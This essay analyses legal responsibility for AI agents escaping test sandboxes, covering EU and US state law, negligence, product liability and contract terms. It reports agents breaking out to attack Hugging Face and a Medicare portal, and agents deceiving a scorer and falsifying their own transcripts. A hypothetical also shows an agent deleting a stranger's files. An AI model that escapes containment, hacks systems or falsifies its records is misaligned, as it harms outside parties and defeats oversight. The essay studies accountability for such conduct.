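Suppose waiting costs $100,000. If the harm would cost $10 million, its probability p must be below 1% to justify starting the agent, which 300 clean runs could support. If the harm would cost $1 billion, p must be below 0.01%, which needs 30,000 clean runs. The developer pays for the delay, but much of the cost of the harm falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face. A developer that counts only its own costs will therefore start too early, which is a reason for a law to set the standard.

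### Seven rules and one question

Before the incidents of summer 2026, none of the main rules in Europe and the United States clearly required a developer to prove that an internal test environment was isolated.

| Rule | What a company has to show | To whom and when | Proof of isolation before summer 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That it assesses and reduces large-scale risks from its most advanced models | The European Commission's AI Office, on request; enforcement began on 2 August 2026 | No clear duty, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such tests |
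| EU Code of Practice | How a company that signed the code manages those risks | The AI Office, before a model goes on sale | No, because the report is tied to the sale |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | That a digital product is secure | Market authorities; most duties start in December 2027 | No, because a private test environment is not a product on sale |
| California's SB 53 | How a developer approaches catastrophic risk, including from internal use | The public and a state office, since January 2026 | No |
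| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same | The public and the state, from 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Broadly the same, plus a yearly independent audit | The public and the state, from 2028 | No |
| White House accord | Safety controls, through independent assessment | Outside assessors, since September 2026, voluntarily | No |

### What California requires of developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, causes more than 50 deaths or serious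 injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

A developer's framework has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. That could include a hacking test, but the developer decides what to promise. It would have to provide sealed test networks if its framework promised them, but the law would not clearly require a connection test if the framework did not mention networks.

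Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must publish a report on a model before releasing it, but giving the model to another company mainly for evaluation does not count as a release. A laboratory could so send a model to a contractor such as Irregular for evaluation without publishing a report first.

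Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law, SB 53, secures only a disclosure of intentions. It contrasts this with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required audits and created a dedicated board, but that the governor vetoed. An early draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final version does not require them.

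Stanford's criticism is largely right, although the law does more than make developers publish a plan. A large developer that makes a false statement about its framework, or fails to follow it, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But the state's attorney general has to discover the violation and bring the case. Another law firm, Akerman, points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to check whether developers follow their frameworks.

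New York's law imposes similar duties, but it had not taken effect when the agents attacked. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, all three state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the developer is based.

### Would an Illinois audit have found the open route?

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended.

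The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the work to take place on its premises and restrict note-taking.

The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any serious departures and assesses the developer's internal controls, including who is responsible for implementation by contractors. The last point is useful after the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later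 one.

If this law had been in full force at the start of 2026, an auditor would have compared OpenAI's practice with its published framework. If OpenAI had promised in the framework that test agents could not reach the internet, the auditor could have asked for evidence and might have found that the package service was connected to it. Without such a promise, the auditor could have found substantial compliance, and the connection could have stayed open.

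A yearly audit also cannot check each new configuration. OpenAI repaired its package service after 4 July, and agents got through the new version within days. An audit could check whether the company does its own test before every run, but a working process does not guarantee a good decision, as OpenAI's response to the correct alert of 27 June showed.

Employees may notice problems that an auditor misses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois requires an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. A report from the team that saw the agent online in May might have reached OpenAI's leaders this way. California already had an anonymous channel, but both laws limit reports to suspected violations and specific, substantial dangers linked to catastrophic risk, so the employee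 would have had to recognise an odd network connection as one of these.

### Does SB 53 cover the escapes?

California also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Forkast, a news site, reports that this covers only death, injury or catastrophic harm, which is slightly too narrow. The law defines four kinds of incident:

- someone obtains or alters a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without permission, and a person is killed or injured
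- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured
- a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last kind does not require an injury. It excludes behaviour during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so it does not exclude every evaluation, as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, suggests.

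OpenAI's agents arguably meet part of this definition. They looked for ways to deceive a scorer, and some put false commands or results in their own records. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But to require a report, the state would also have to link the attack, which reached five customer datasets, to a materially higher risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's incidents fit the definition less well, because its models got online through an open connection without needing to deceive Anthropic.

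The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports, citing Politico, that none of the summer's incidents triggered California's AI law. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, finds it "far from clear" whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the California, New York or Illinois definitions. The institute's reading is better, at least for OpenAI, because the answer depends on how a court would interpret "materially increased catastrophic risk".

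Illinois has nearly the same definition but shortens the deadline to 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. A shorter deadline would not have helped in May, when OpenAI knew of no victim. A law would cover such a warning only if it required developers to report failures of a test boundary even when nobody was harmed.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. It also asked for stronger security throughout development, so that models could not get around internal controls. This would address the gap in principle, but its effect would depend on which tests the law required. A connection test would catch mistakes like Irregular's, but the law would also have to require developers to attack the services around the sandbox to catch flaws like the one in OpenAI's package service.

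### When does the EU AI Act start to apply?

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* lists cyber offences and AI acting outside human control among these risks. Article 55 requires the providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from development, to document their safety tests, and to report serious incidents.

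That seems to cover a hacking test that isn't fully contained. But Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* interpreted the rules differently. The official said that the Commission will not apply them during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

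Under this reading, the duty would begin only when the boundary failed, so the Commission could act after an escape, but no one would have to prove containment beforehand. A stronger argument for a prior duty is that Article 55 refers to risks from development. That reference would mean little if the exemption covered every test. The exemption is also harder to claim for a model that is already on sale when its developer tests it. No court has settled either point.

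The duty to report serious incidents has a second gap. The Act defines these incidents mainly by results such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intruder can copy private code without causing any of them. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, helps providers show that they comply with the Act. It narrows the gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches. The code also lists sandboxes among the ways to stop a model from copying its weights out of a company, but it does not require signatories to give the AI Office proof of isolation before each internal test.

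Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, officials said on 31 July, two days before the AI Office could enforce the rules. The Commission therefore knew about the incidents despite the gap in the reporting duty, but only because the companies chose to tell it.

### What the Commission has done since August

On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

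On 9 October Virkkunen convened the Commission's panel of scientific experts and cited the summer's incidents. That month the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how each had changed its risk assessments, how many incidents had occurred and which had affected European companies. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports two requests each to OpenAI and Anthropic and gives 24 November as the date of their replies.

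In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not found a breach or imposed a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

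These requests put part of the burden on the companies. A provider that receives one must produce the documents needed to demonstrate its compliance, and it risks a fine if they are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The Office would learn little from an evaluation about the network OpenAI had in July, because the company has since rebuilt it, so records from that time matter more.

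The Commission still has to ask for evidence, and it asked after the agents had escaped. A developer does not need its approval before starting a test. The EU system is closer to affirmative safety than California's because a regulator can demand evidence, but it is much weaker than the approval requirement for nuclear operators.

### What the White House accord adds

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary, but companies that joined it accepted independent assessments of their safety controls more than a year before Illinois requires its first audits. A broad assessment could also examine controls that no state law mentions, such as a test network.

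But the accord is only a promise, so a company breaks no law by falling short of it, and no authority can use it to make the company produce evidence. The company also negotiates what its assessors examine, and OpenAI's November agreements do not focus mainly on containment. The accord may help outsiders find faults, but it does not change who must prove containment.

### Businesses that use someone else's agent

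A business that installs a finished coding agent has few of these duties. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* explains that SB 315 regulates how companies build and govern the most powerful systems, not how businesses use them. SB 53 and Article 55 likewise focus on the model's developer or provider. The AI Act has separate rules for businesses that use AI in high-risk areas such as recruitment, but these are unlikely to cover an agent that repairs software tests. Regulators will not normally ask a business to prove containment before it first runs such an agent, though rules for sectors such as banking may require more.

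But the business controls much of what determines whether a compromise spreads, including the agent's credentials, allow-list and exceptions. Amazon blamed settings of this kind for the Kiro outage. The business and the vendor may each assume that the other has secured everything.

The two can divide the evidence according to who is able to produce it:

| What someone has to show | Who can best show it |
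|---|---|
| Code in the sandbox cannot reach the host | The vendor, with a test that the business can repeat |
| The sandbox is on, and nobody has added a broad exception | The business, from its own settings |
| The agent's credentials cover only its task | The business |
| Permitted services cannot pass traffic on | Whoever runs each service |
| An update has not weakened the protection | The vendor, by announcing changes, and the business, by testing again |

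Government guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), helps with this but does not make it compulsory. The framework recommends safely stopping development and deployment when the risk is unacceptable. However, Wasil and colleagues point out that it does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so each business has to decide.

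The UK NCSC's interim advice on sandboxes and configuration checks is more specific to agents. If staff write down the intended settings and keep the results of each check, the business will have evidence for a customer or insurer. The advice does not require the business to show those records to anyone.

The Cyber Resilience Act will make vendors do some of the work of showing containment. From December 2027, manufacturers of software sold in the EU, including programs that a developer installs, must assess security risks and ship products with secure default settings. Since September 2026 they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Once the main duties begin, authorities may have to decide whether a coding agent that starts with its sandbox off, as Claude Code did in 2026, is secure by default. The vendor would then have to justify that setting, but the business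 would still have to justify turning off any protection itself.

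## Who must prove what after harm is done

Once an agent has harmed an outsider, that person or company usually has to sue for compensation. The ordinary claim is negligence, or carelessness that causes harm. In the United States, England and Australia, the injured party has to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the defendant had to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm to people in the claimant's position.
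- **Breach:** the defendant took less care than that.
- **Causation:** the harm would not have happened without the breach and was a foreseeable result of it.
- **Loss:** the claimant suffered damage for which the law gives compensation.

A court accepts a fact if it is more likely than not to be true, so a claimant whose evidence leaves a point evenly balanced loses on that point. Courts also often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial loss, so a company that spends a month checking its systems after an intrusion may have no claim for the cost, even if it is large.

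A defendant cannot prove that it was careful just by showing that its competitors did the same. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain that US courts look at reasonable practice, which can demand more than common practice. In a 1932 case, a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. The judge, Learned Hand, later wrote the comparison as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

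B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the chance of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Suppose a connection test costs $500, an untested network has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting a model attack a real company, and the average harm is $2 million. P × L is then $2,000, which is more than the $500 test, so skipping the test is careless even if every other laboratory skips it.

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as NIST's risk framework, already have legal force because a claimant can use them to show what reasonable care looks like. The NCSC's advice on sandboxes could serve the same purpose. But the claimant still has to show that the defendant departed from it, which usually takes evidence from inside the defendant's company.

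### When only the defendant has the evidence

The developer or the business that ran the agent has the agent's logs and settings, and often the only copy of the model. By the time of a trial, it may have rebuilt the network or withdrawn the model, so nobody can repeat the event.

Missing evidence can defeat a claim even when someone was clearly at fault. Suppose exactly one of three companies caused an escape, and the evidence gives a 40% chance that it was the model maker, 35% that it was the tool maker and 25% that it was the business using the agent. None of these chances exceeds 50%, so a claimant who sues all three could lose every case.

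A victim may not know it has a claim. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government released to parliament. The agent, assigned to research medical spending, failed to get non-public data from another agency, then entered the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

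OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

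At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That explanation is weak, because OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, and Kwon accepted that it should have. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. Services Australia was slow too, but only after OpenAI had kept the breach to itself for four weeks.

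OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. To dispute this in court, Services Australia would have to prove what the agent took, using server logs from June or OpenAI's records. The government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to make reporting of such incidents mandatory. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

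### Inferring carelessness from the accident

Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not show what had gone wrong inside, but barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone is careless. The usual conditions are that such an accident rarely happens without carelessness, that the defendant controlled whatever caused it, and that the claimant did not cause it. In most US states, the jury may then infer carelessness but does not have to.

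Whether an agent's escape meets the first condition depends on how well careful operators' sandboxes hold. Suppose 10% of operators are careless and have a 1% chance of an escape in a year, while careful operators have a 0.01% chance. The chance that an operator whose agent escaped was careless is then:

(0.1 × 0.01) ÷ (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 92%

If careful operators instead have a 0.5% chance of an escape, the result falls to about 18%, and the escape alone proves little. Security specialists disagree about whether the July intrusion showed poor engineering or a limit of sandboxing, and that question could therefore decide a lawsuit. A developer that blames the limits of sandboxing weakens the inference that it was careless, but it then has to explain why it ran a dangerous agent in a sandbox it did not expect to hold.

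The second condition is hard to meet when several companies each control part of the system. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from surgery with an injured shoulder and could not say who had caused the injury. The California Supreme Court allowed the inference against all the doctors and nurses who had charge of him, which put pressure on them to explain what had happened. Someone harmed by an agent could argue for the same treatment, but courts have applied the case sparingly.

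### Making the defendant hand over its records

In the United States, a claimant whose lawsuit survives the first challenges can demand relevant documents from the defendant and question its witnesses under oath. This process, called discovery, could give the claimant an agent's logs, the sandbox settings and messages between staff. The court can penalise a party that destroys relevant records.

Discovery helps only if the claimant knows whom to sue and the records exist. Few developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged what their agents did. Records can also be unreliable. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, so a claimant would also need to ask for network logs that the agents could not access.

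Public authorities can demand records without suing first. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, which had examined incidents for OpenAI and Anthropic.

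On 14 October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, in requests of more than 50 pages each. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. By early November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company, and an investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law.

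To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. That may be hard if an intrusion mainly affected another company. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company misled consumers about something important to them. It could use internal records to prove this if a company advertised its safety controls while its staff knew that agents were getting past them.

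The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. That description does not fit the Hugging Face intrusion well, because nobody told the agents to attack the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable for harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. This conclusion does not depend on whether the agents followed instructions, because a developer can be careless either way.

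### What OpenAI knew before July

Two lawsuits over the intrusion also concern what OpenAI knew. LASST, a nonprofit law group, sued on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It accuses OpenAI of knowing that hundreds of agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Hugging Face is not part of the lawsuit. LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and resources it spent on the incident, a basis OpenAI will probably challenge (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*).

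California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had publicly disclosed. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations. OpenAI replied that it has cooperated and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has. No court has ruled on these allegations.

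OpenAI's own report gives several dates for when it "knew", from May, when staff first saw an agent online without permission, to 20 July, when the company linked its agents to Hugging Face. A claim that OpenAI knowingly let its agents attack Hugging Face would need more evidence than this record provides. Negligence requires only that a reasonable developer would have seen the danger, and the events of May and June are good evidence of that.

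### Who accesses a computer when an agent does?

No court had ruled on the July intrusion by late 2026, but a US appeals court had ruled on an agent's access to a website. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the site, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. A trial court ordered Perplexity to stop. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled that order in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, and on 10 September it left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

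The law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court treated the assistant as a tool, not a person. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The court therefore reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

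The court limited its ruling to this product and the word "access". It said it was not deciding whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, "including tort claims" (quoted in Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). Tort claims include negligence. The digital-rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, quotes the judges as saying there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

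National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* lists facts that could lead to a different result, such as the provider's own infrastructure contacting the other company's servers or the agent acting without a user's instruction. Both were true in July. OpenAI ran the agents itself, so it could not argue that a user, rather than OpenAI, had accessed Hugging Face. But a claimant under the federal law would have to prove that OpenAI accessed the systems intentionally, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended that access.

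The Ninth Circuit reached the same result under California's anti-hacking law, the basis of one of LASST's claims. But LASST sued in state court, which does not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

In the EU, some victims will not have to prove carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products and counts software as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive applies to products that go on the market, or into service, after 8 December 2026. Courts may have to decide how to treat an agent that went on sale before then and has since changed through updates.

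A directive works through national laws, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for passing them. If a country is late, a victim there generally cannot enforce the Directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it where they can. Countries may not offer more or less protection than the Directive provides, so they should differ mainly in timing and court procedure.

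Only individuals can claim under the Directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. As a company, Hugging Face could not have used it even if it had applied in July. A business has to rely on negligence, a contract or another national rule. The Directive also does not cover the copying of private data, so a person whose data leaks will usually need data-protection law. The EU had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but Kierans and colleagues note that it abandoned the proposal in early 2025.

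The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and the link between them. Manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people they injure, as Mondaq's *Defective by Design* points out. The Directive addresses this with a right to evidence. If the claimant presents enough to make the claim plausible, the court can make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume some facts:

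| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product is defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use | The product is defective |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
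| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The last one may matter most for agents, but its "likely" standard helps claimants more in some countries than in others. In Germany a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, so having to show only that it is likely lowers the claimant's burden. In a country such as Ireland, where a fact needs only to be more likely than not, the standard may change little unless courts interpret "likely" as requiring less than that.

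A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving a defence, for example that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It cannot rely on the defect having arisen after sale if the cause was an update under its control or its failure to supply a necessary one. A developer whose agent had never gone on the market or into service would have a complete defence. Putting a product into service means its first commercial use in the EU, so it is unclear whether a laboratory's internal test there would count.

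### One escape and four parties

Suppose a travel agency in the EU buys a coding agent and connects it to another company's file-transfer tool. Both products went on sale in 2027. The agent's commands run in a sandbox with no internet access, but the tool runs outside the sandbox and is supposed to reach only the agency's backup server. To fix an error, an employee turns on the tool's "remote mode", which switches off its allow-list. The manual mentions this effect in one line, but the settings page doesn't mention it.

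The agent has to delete old backups. It cannot find the backup server, so it looks for similar addresses and gets into a home server protected by a weak password. It deletes everything there, including Lena's family photographs and her bakery's accounts. Lena has no contract with any of the companies.

| | In negligence | Under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | Each company she sues owed her a duty and was careless, and this caused her loss | The agent or the tool was defective and destroyed her photographs |
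| Model maker | Nothing at first; if Lena's case is credible, that it tested for this behaviour and took reasonable steps to limit it | Facts that rebut a presumption, or a defence |
| Tool maker | Nothing at first; then that its settings and warning were reasonable | The same, or that it supplied free, open-source software outside any business |
| Travel agency | Nothing at first; then that it checked the new setting with reasonable care | Usually nothing, because it neither made nor supplied the products |

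Lena's best negligence claim is against the travel agency, which changed the setting and could have found the open connection with a cheap test. Lee and Ramsden (2026), in *Your AI Vendor's Test Just Broke Containment*, advise businesses to block agents' outbound connections by default, allow only narrow and temporary exceptions, and monitor what the agents do. Lena could use this advice as evidence of what reasonable care required, although official guidance such as the NCSC's would carry more weight than a law firm's. The agency would answer that the settings page misled its employee, but that argument would also help Lena's claim against the tool maker.

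In a claim against the model maker, Lena could cite Qu and colleagues' finding that the same model exceeded its task far more often in some products than in others. That suggests a maker can reduce the problem by design. The maker would reply that the agent could not have reached Lena without the agency's mistake. That reply might not defeat her claim, because two careless acts can both cause the same harm, and a maker can foresee that customers will sometimes choose bad settings.

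Under the Directive, if a product defect contributed to the damage, the agency's mistake does not reduce what the makers owe Lena. The agency would become liable as a manufacturer only if it had substantially modified a product, and using a setting that the tool maker provided probably does not count. So the agency may owe nothing under the Directive, even though its mistake opened the connection. Either of the two makers could have to pay Lena in full, but she could not collect twice.

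Lena first has to establish a defect. She could argue that deleting a stranger's files was an obvious malfunction, while the model maker might argue that the agent did what its instructions implied. If the model maker refuses to disclose the agent's logs after a court order, the court presumes a defect. The model maker might also be liable for a defect in the tool if it supplied or approved the tool as part of its product, but merely allowing other tools to connect is unlikely to be enough.

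Even if Lena wins, she may not recover much. Her bakery's accounts are business data, so she can claim for them only outside the Directive. National law determines whether she gets anything for the sentimental value of the photographs, and the court may reduce the award because of her weak password.

### How contracts move the burden

The companies can agree among themselves who pays and who has to prove what. The terms in this example are illustrative. Suppose Lena wins €5,000 from the model maker, which then turns to its contract with the travel agency:

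- **Warranty.** The model maker promised that the agent's sandbox would block internet access. If the agency wants compensation for its own losses, it has to show only that the promise was false, not that the maker was careless. But the sandbox did block access, and the agent got out through a tool that the promise did not cover.
- **Shared responsibility.** The maker agreed to secure the sandbox, and the agency agreed to secure any tools it connected. The agency now has to show that it checked the tool's settings.
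- **Indemnity.** The agency agreed to "reimburse the supplier for third-party claims caused by the customer's configuration". The maker has to prove that remote mode caused Lena's claim. If it succeeds, the agency pays the €5,000, even though Lena could not have claimed it from the agency under the Directive.
- **Insurance exclusion.** The agency's policy covers damage to others but excludes "loss arising from autonomous software". The agency normally has to prove that the loss falls within the policy, and the insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies. They may then argue over whether an agent carrying out an employee's request was autonomous.

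The agency should therefore keep dated records of its settings and who changed them. Without these records, it might not be able to show that remote mode was off at the time, or that an update had turned it on.

None of these terms binds Lena, because she did not agree to them. The Directive also expressly prevents a contract from limiting a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If the agency goes bankrupt before it pays the indemnity, the model maker bears the loss and Lena keeps her compensation. She could possibly use the contract as evidence, since the shared-responsibility term shows that the agency knew it had to secure the tool.

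A website's terms of use can bind a company that accepted them. The Ninth Circuit left Amazon free to enforce its terms against unwanted agents. Ropes & Gray cites an earlier dispute in which the data company hiQ defeated LinkedIn's anti-hacking claim on appeal. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

The Directive lets companies shift the final cost in one situation. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree in advance not to reclaim compensation from that company if the software proves defective. If the file-transfer tool had come from a three-person firm and the model maker had sold it as part of the agent, the model maker could have agreed to bear the whole cost. Lena could still have sued the small firm directly.
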